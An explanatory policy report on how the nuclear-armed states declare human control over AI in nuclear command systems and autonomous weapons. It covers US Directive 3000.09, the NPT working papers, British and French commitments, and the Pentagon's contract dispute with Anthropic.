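# Human control over AI in conventional and nuclear weapons: what the nuclear-armed states have declared and what it commits them to

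## Nuclear command systems, autonomous weapons and how states declare policy

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, which is why the Associated Press refers to countries "possessing or believed to possess" the weapons in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises the first five as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

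All nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in artificial intelligence for their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). Most have also declared publicly what they intend to keep under human control. These declarations are hard to interpret without some idea of how a nuclear order comes about, because a promise of "human control" can cover one step of the process or all of them.

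### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links that detect an attack, inform a leader and carry out or cancel an order to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, from infrared satellites to plain telephone lines. They describe its governing rule as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and must never go off without that order or by accident. These two requirements are in tension because anything that speeds up a valid order, including automation, may also remove a step at which someone could have caught an invalid one.

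The American system is by far the best documented, and others differ from it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as smaller and under councils led by their prime ministers. Still, any state that plans to answer an attack while it is under way must go through much the same sequence: detection, assessment, presentation of options, decision, transmission of the order, launch and termination. A state that meant to strike first would begin with the presentation of options.

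Computers have been used in this sequence since the Cold War, and most of them follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat reading passes a certain threshold. SIPRI calls this rule-based AI. Engineers can predict its behaviour and trace every output to a rule, but it works poorly in situations the programmers did not foresee. In machine learning, programmers instead supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match them. The model can then handle inputs that were not among the examples, such as a new satellite image, but its developers often cannot explain a particular output.

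Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that nuclear crises are rare, which leaves little data to train AI on. Older automation has also made errors, as in 1983, when a malfunction caused the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system to report American missiles that did not exist. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, reserve "AI" in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for systems that learn from data, whereas SIPRI also counts systems that do not. Whether a state "already uses AI" in nuclear command therefore depends partly on the definition used.

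Satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it along its path. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor agree. Machine learning could search the sensor data for faint or unusual patterns, combine data from different sensors faster and help distinguish real warheads from decoys.

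Assessment means judging whether an attack is really in progress. Software already merges the sensor feeds and calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to target, but an officer makes the judgement. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official handbook, describes the assessment for North America as a combination of sensor data and a judgement of their validity by the commander of the continent's air and missile warning command. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the country's most senior military officer receive the assessment in an emergency conference. A learned model could be added to estimate how likely the alarm is to be false, and the commander would then be judging the model's estimate as well as the radar data.

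Militaries prepare nuclear strike options long before any crisis. Commanders nominate targets, intelligence analysts rate how well each would withstand a nuclear blast, and planners match weapons to them. In a crisis, software presents the options and their consequences to leaders who may have very little time to decide. Saltini and colleagues expect machine learning to go further by continually generating and re-ranking options as new intelligence arrives, which they call adaptive targeting. Such software is decision support, meaning that it analyses or recommends and a person formally decides. The long-standing worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Su and colleagues fear that operators may in time mistake a machine's suggestion for their own conclusion.

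In the United States, the President alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. India gives that authority to a political council under its prime minister. The head of the American nuclear forces told an audience that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Once the President has decided, the order goes to the forces as an emergency action message, with codes that prove it genuine. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists sending this message among the system's basic functions. Pre-programmed equipment can already compose it quickly once a person has given the order. Powerful low-frequency transmitters reach submarines under water, and aircraft stand by to relay orders if an enemy destroys the ground stations. Machine learning could route messages around damaged or jammed links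 faster than a human operator.

Crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry out a launch, and an airborne post can fire the land-based missiles if the ground control centres fail. Rule-based software has long helped to aim and guide the missiles, and machine-learning systems could improve their navigation. An uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear warhead would pose a harder problem for human control, because its software might still be making choices long after launch.

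Termination means cancelling orders not yet carried out, holding back the remaining weapons and ending the exchange. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so termination affects only weapons not yet launched. The commander needs working links to the surviving forces and a reliable picture of the damage on both sides. Machine learning would most likely be used to help meet these two needs, though published discussion of AI in NC3 is mostly about warning and decision support.

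How far states have integrated AI into nuclear command systems is mostly secret. Saltini and colleagues concluded from official documents and statements, research-centre work and other open literature that integration was very probably under way in the United States. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the American nuclear commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast data streams.

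That commander's predecessor hoped for closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, and most NC3 systems already serve both kinds of mission, so software bought for one may end up being used for the other.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The vocabulary of human control comes largely from a separate debate about conventional weapons, meaning those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, based its own test on the same two functions. States dispute the exact definition and have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

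A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The crew of an American Reaper drone, for example, pick out a target on a video feed and release the missile themselves. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on many warships, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody approves or supervises the attack. The Israeli Harpy, a small drone with a built-in warhead, flies to an area its operators have chosen, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar it finds.

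These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which a sailor must fire it, so changing the mode changes its category. People also remain responsible for the Harpy, since they choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch. Su and colleagues report that American officials also object to "human in the loop" because it suggests that a person guides the weapon all the way to impact, which is rarely possible in practice. Under the definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a human operator need only select the specific targets and authorise the attack on them, so a missile that flies on alone afterwards can still qualify.

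The phrase fits nuclear policy less well, because a drone strike has one crew and one target, while a nuclear order passes through sensors, analysts, commanders, advisers, a leader and launch crews. A person can make the decision even when software has shaped nearly everything that person knows.

### Where states put their promises

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use its weapons. It is meant for adversaries and allies as much as for the government's own forces, and it appears in several kinds of document, some much easier to change than others.

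| Kind of text | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine or posture review | Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024; the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 | The leader or government of the day; a presidential order approved the Russian text |
| Military directive | The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (2023 version) | The leadership of the defence ministry, without a vote in the legislature |
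| Statute | Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025; North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces | The legislature; in the United States, with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote over a veto |
| Joint statement | Presidents Biden and Xi on human control, November 2024 | Both governments together; either can abandon its own half |
| Working paper | The French, British and American paper for the 2022 NPT review conference | The states that submitted it, by issuing another |
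| UN vote | General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The Assembly, by a new resolution; each state can vote differently next time |

A doctrine carries the leader's authority, but a successor can quickly replace it. A directive has less authority but affects practice sooner, because officers and weapons buyers have to follow it. A statute is the hardest to undo, at least where the legislature is independent. In North Korea, there is little difference between law and the leader's wishes. Legislators can also use weak wording. For example, Congress wrote in Section 1638 that AI efforts "should not compromise" human action in carrying out the President's decisions.

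According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the President issues nuclear guidance, the Secretary of Defense adds detail, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns it into instructions for commanders. Most of that guidance is classified, so outsiders can compare the public declarations with one another but seldom with the plans.

Most of the diplomatic texts are political commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal obligation. Biden and Xi signed no document; each government published its own account of their meeting. A working paper submitted to a conference expresses its sponsors' position even if the conference ignores it. States can also endorse the outcome of a summit, as several nuclear-armed states did at the 2024 meeting on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. A UN vote is the least precise way to declare policy, because a state can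 only vote for, vote against or abstain on a text that others drafted. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, which calls for human control and oversight of NC3, although most of them promise human control over nuclear use elsewhere.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made that promise in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not. In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary gave his assurance in February 2026, and Russia included one in its national report to that year's NPT review conference, as the Arms Control Association records. The wordings differ, and some cover earlier steps between warning and launch than others.

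The same governments promise less on conventional weapons, and their promises differ. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Britain says the degree of human involvement should depend on the weapon and the setting, while Pakistan has proposed international restrictions. Russia objects to the term "meaningful human control". Many other states and campaigners want that standard for all use of force, but it has no agreed legal definition. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement reached at the latest UN talks on autonomous weapons, which closed in November 2026. Delegates left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

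## United States policy on AI in conventional and nuclear weapons

The United States has a flexible standard of human control for conventional weapons and a much firmer one for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense wants commanders and operators of conventional weapons to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon. Administrations of both parties have promised to keep a person in the loop for nuclear weapons, without listing any exceptions.

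| | Conventional weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Nuclear Posture Review (2022); section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025; national report to the NPT conference (2026) |
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the President's decisions |
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | Yes, and only the President can order one |
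| Exceptions | Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, and one official can waive it for others | None published |

The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and some documents from 2026 carry only that name.

### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version (2023). It binds the department's offices and forces, from a weapon's design to its use in war.

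The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes human-on-the-loop weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The directive therefore classes what most people call a human-in-the-loop weapon as semi-autonomous.

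The directive classifies a weapon by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. The operator can choose a specific target group instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator sends a missile against one column of tanks and the missile picks a tank within the column, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to look for any tank of a given model in a valley, it is autonomous. The Harpy drone, which dives on whatever radar it finds, is autonomous under this definition.

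Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch are harder to classify because, as with Phalanx's modes, the category depends on how the crew uses the weapon. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update.

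The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The 2012 version had the same requirement, and neither version defines "appropriate levels", though other provisions give the phrase some of its meaning. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself, and must let them switch functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

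The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, by choosing the weapon, the area, the hours of operation and the kind of target. The directive also accepts some risk of attacks on the wrong target. It asks that this risk be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never attacking.

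The main safeguard is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must normally pass twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. For the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. By then, developers must have shown that operators can use the weapon lawfully and with care, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If a later change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, the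 weapon must pass both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects as targets;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

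The third exemption was added in 2023. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt. The directive does not cover some things, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon.

The directive never mentions nuclear weapons, so they are not on its list of exclusions. An uncrewed nuclear vehicle that chose its own targets would therefore need the senior review and would also have to meet the separate nuclear commitments.

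The directive bans no weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). He called the new version "not a major policy change". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was written to correct the common belief that American policy requires a human in the loop for every weapon. According to the paper, the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy then being updated, and the 2023 text does not use it either. An American commander may lawfully field a weapon that picks and attacks human targets without supervision, if the senior officials approve it.

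### The order to rewrite it

The directive's text did not change in 2025. Pressure to change it came in 2026, first through the department's new AI strategy. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January, he told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took this to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. That month Hegseth also defined "responsible AI", and Lawfare reported that a core part of his definition was "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely".

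The department's 2020 ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 still incorporates, define "responsible" by how people behave: personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgement and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does. Hegseth's phrase instead describes qualities of the software. A secretary's strategy does not amend a directive, so department policy now contains both usages.

President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest known text. A classified change is possible, though the department published both earlier versions.

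The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It tells the department to adopt AI faster and to keep systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it leaves commanders accountable for obeying the law. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. Having a human on the loop would meet that definition, and so might having a person review the results after an attack and adjust the system before the next one. In the same document, Trump accuses competitors of "little regard for appropriate human oversight" but sets no standard of human judgement for American weapons.

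Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to warn against haste and asked how the department would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The department has meanwhile been preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo on 30 November set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

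In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write the senior review into law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets more specific requirements than the directive does. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, end its attacks and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would have to log failures and near misses.

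The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. Neither version was law on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

### The nuclear promises

The Biden administration made the fullest promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which set out its nuclear policy. It promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The joint working paper with Britain and France had used much the same wording two months earlier. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning, assessment and advice that reach the President beforehand.

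Congress followed in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, with different coverage. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the provision more fully than most accounts. Congress declared that AI efforts should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and it named three ways in which that might happen:

- through the functioning of the weapons themselves;
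- through "the validation of communications from command authorities", which means checking that an order is genuine;
- through a weakening of the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the President's decisions.

The first two safeguards in section 1638 address technical systems in more detail than the posture review does, but the section does not cover the information on which the President decides. A machine could assess an attack and draft the options without affecting any of the three safeguards, provided that people carried out the order. The provision is also only a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

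The Trump administration gave its version in May 2026, in the American national report for the NPT review conference. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the report commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The new text sounds firmer than the 2022 wording because it adds "in all cases", but it also drops "all actions critical to", which could matter more. The 2022 wording required officials to keep a person in the loop at every critical action. The 2026 wording can be read the same way, but a government could also claim to satisfy it with one person somewhere in the process of informing the President. The administration has not explained the change, which may be only an editor's shortening.

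Trump's officials have discarded much of their predecessors' AI policy, but they kept the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, including the word "informing". The Biden White House's 2024 framework on AI governance in national security, issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25, supported that promise with a rule. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 removed the rule in June 2026, a month after the national report, by rescinding the memorandum "and associated guidance". It ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could restore the prohibition. Unless one of them does, agencies no longer have that internal order to keep the promise American diplomats gave to the NPT conference.

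The Senate committee's draft act for 2027 would forbid the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", an idea that members of both parties first proposed in 2023. This would be the first outright legal prohibition, but it would cover only that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons in a separate bill, but the committee left it out.

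The United States has also made this commitment with other governments. In 2024, for example, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the Trump administration voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### The sentence missing from the Political Declaration

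The United States had earlier tried to get other states to make the nuclear promise, but the attempt lasted less than a year. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department presented a voluntary Political Declaration on the military use of AI and invited other states to join it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, one of its twelve proposals called on states to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

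The State Department dropped that sentence from the revised declaration, which it opened for endorsement in November 2023. The revised declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. Its ten measures cover matters such as legal reviews, testing, training, unintended bias and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The November text does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the United States wanted as many endorsements as possible, and nearly all the states whose support it sought have no nuclear weapons, so they have no decisions about nuclear use to keep under human control. Some of them also oppose nuclear weapons altogether and might have been reluctant to sign a text on managing their use responsibly. The omission is unlikely to reflect a change in American nuclear policy, because the United States endorsed almost the same sentence at the REAIM summit in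 South Korea in 2024.

The omission did have a cost. More than fifty states eventually endorsed the declaration, and their endorsement carries no commitment on nuclear weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The US government's own rules leave open whether it would accept a limit set by someone else. Its dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has come closest to settling this.

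Anthropic's contract terms included safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to remove these safeguards, and the company refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. The designation is meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

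Anthropic challenged the designations in court, and the rulings so far conflict. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

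NSPM-11 turned the government's position into a general rule. It orders agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

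The government has a serious argument here. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not a company's management, answer for the use of force. A supplier that can withdraw a model or change its behaviour during a war has some power over operations that voters never gave it. A contract limit might also be unclear in a crisis, because the Pentagon and the company could disagree over whether a missile defence system counts as "fully autonomous". The memorandum calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", which any defence ministry would want.

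However, the government could insist that no vendor be able to switch off a deployed model and still agree in a contract not to use that model in weapons that nobody supervises. It declined to do so. This does not show that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in such a weapon, and the appeals court did not have to decide whether it should.

The dispute does show that Washington treats its restraint on conventional weapons as its own to adjust. The department can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09 on its own, but it would need a company's consent to change a contract term. "Any lawful use" also permits more than the directive does.

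### Why Washington wants flexibility

American officials defend the conventional standard on practical grounds. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the government argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation, and that the right level can differ between types of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The Phalanx gun on a warship, for example, defends against missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. Its targets are objects, and there are usually few civilians in the open sea around the ship, so requiring approval would endanger the crew and protect almost nobody. A weapon that searched for people in a city would need far tighter control, so a single rule for both would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the city.

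The 2018 paper also separates human judgement from manual control. An operator with a few seconds and a blurred picture may add very little by pressing a button. A commander who knows the weapon's test results, has studied the area and has set limits of time and place may contribute much more, even though nobody approves the individual shot. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, and an accurate machine might sometimes do this better than a frightened soldier. The White House made a related claim in NSPM-11, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

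Enemy capabilities strengthen the case for allowing lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that needs human approval also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior American leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A unilateral American ban would not stop those competitors from developing them.

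These arguments also explain why the nuclear standard can be stricter. A nuclear order is a single decision, while a conventional war may involve thousands of attacks a day, so keeping people in the loop is much less of a burden for nuclear weapons. The argument from speed still applies, though, because a President warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to respond, and "informing" covers the software that would summarize the situation in that time.

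The main criticism is that the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the directive with recognising the value of human judgement, but it and Arms Control Today both faulted the revision for repeating the 2012 phrase without making it clearer. Officials could approve a weapon that gave its operators almost no part in an attack, and nobody could show that they had breached the directive.

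Defenders can argue that the senior review defines the phrase weapon by weapon, but outsiders cannot see the results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon when reporters asked about the reviews. Congress has since sought more information about the process. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on the notification of waivers under the directive, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

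The official argument justifies requiring different levels of human judgement for different weapons, but not leaving the minimum unstated. The Senate committee's draft keeps the flexible phrase and still sets a minimum, requiring supervision, a means of stopping an attack and a record of how the system chose its targets. The Republican majority accepted that text, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

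Another gap, which may grow faster, is that the directive covers only weapons, and software that recommends targets to a person does not count as a weapon under its terms. The military has used such software, the Maven Smart System, in targeting since at least 2019, including in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by Just Security. If a program proposes targets faster than officers can examine them, a human still formally selects each one, so the weapon that strikes it remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

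CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. The House committee has made a similar proposal, to revise the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that revision a "big change".

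## British and French policy

Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine hidden at sea, and each gives one elected politician sole authority to order nuclear use. An attacker could not count on destroying that submarine, so neither government has to fire before incoming missiles land. Both therefore give up less by promising human control than a state that feared losing its missiles on the ground would.

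Britain and France are both more permissive about conventional weapons than nuclear ones. Britain declines to define autonomous weapons. France rejects them, but defines them so narrowly that its ban affects little that its forces want.

### "Human political control"

The British promise dates from 15 June 2022, when Boris Johnson's government published the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The government undertook to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of "any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear states to do the same. The promise does not exclude AI because the ministry saw possible benefits as well as risks. It feared that AI might encourage "machine-speed escalation", but thought that better modelling and better-informed decisions could make a miscalculation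 less likely.

The ministry also defines AI broadly, including rule-based programs as well as machine learning, so "any use of AI" may cover software that has been running in British nuclear systems for years.

"Political" refers to the Prime Minister. The UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), which officials circulated for comment before the 2026 NPT conference, says that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". Britain would therefore break its promise if an admiral launched a missile on his own judgement, even though a human would have been in control. An automatic retaliation system would also be hard to reconcile with the promise, even if a prime minister had approved the system in advance.

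The sentence does not cover the information the Prime Minister receives. A prime minister who ordered a strike because software had wrongly reported an attack would have exercised political control throughout. According to evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, published by the UK Parliament, the information that reaches humans matters even where they control the use of the weapons. The sentence also does not mention the people who transmit the order or carry it out.

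Political control can also rest on a decision made long in advance. Each new British prime minister writes a sealed letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Before opening it, a commander would have to judge from the signals reaching him, or their absence, that no government was left.

Britain's best defence of its position may be how it operates its nuclear forces rather than how it words its policy. According to the draft report, submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, and since 1994 Britain has not aimed its missiles at any state. Officials say both measures allow more time for a decision, which gives the Prime Minister a chance to question a doubtful report. A government could presumably shorten the notice in a crisis.

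The UK Government published the final version, *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February 2026. Stephen Doughty (2026), the Foreign Office minister, presented it to Parliament as a review of British progress on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 has maintained the promise. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, repeated it almost word for word in an answer reported in UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. That headline overstates his answer, which again allowed for "any use of AI in our strategic systems". He also said that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, but named no projects.

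In June 2025, the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft would carry American bombs. The 2022 sentence refers to "our nuclear weapons", so it does not obviously cover these bombs. The American promise would cover them, and under NATO's arrangements both the President and the Prime Minister would have to authorise a nuclear mission.

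### The joint paper of August 2022

Six weeks after the British strategy appeared, France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 1 August. In it, they undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. The scope of "informing and executing" is disputed, but unlike the British sentence, the phrase at least covers steps before and after the leader's decision.

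The paper does not mention artificial intelligence. Its sentence on human control begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were promising to continue what they already did. The sentence is the seventh of nine items in a paragraph on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The governments offered these items as "elements of risk reduction that the Review Conference could endorse".

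The two items just before the sentence on human involvement are the most relevant to human control. In one, the three governments say that they continue to set up procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In the other, they promise to keep the weapons safe, secure and under "persistent positive control", to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. Human involvement does little good if a leader has no time to think, so the item on time may matter as much as the sentence on human involvement, though it is vaguer because it sets no minimum.

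The other six items are more general. The three governments:

- affirm the importance of preserving the record of non-use since 1945;
- seek dialogue with other states, nuclear and non-nuclear, to avoid misreading one another;
- commit themselves to transparency about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets;
- state that they do not target their weapons at any other state's territory;
- offer to help create secure communication channels between the capitals of nuclear-weapon states;
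- promote research and talks on how to verify disarmament.

An earlier part of the paper covers disarmament itself, including a moratorium on nuclear tests and negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shaped the text. It reaffirms the January 2022 statement in which the leaders of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also condemns Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" and calls on Russia to return to that statement. The list of responsible practices was therefore partly a rebuke to Russia, which was unlikely to agree to it. Russia blocked the conference's final document because of other passages, and the conference never endorsed the list.

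### France's nuclear promise

The joint paper of August 2022 is the main source of France's promise of human control over nuclear weapons. France has made no national statement as prominent as the British one of June 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, France's national report for the 2026 NPT conference recalls the August 2022 commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

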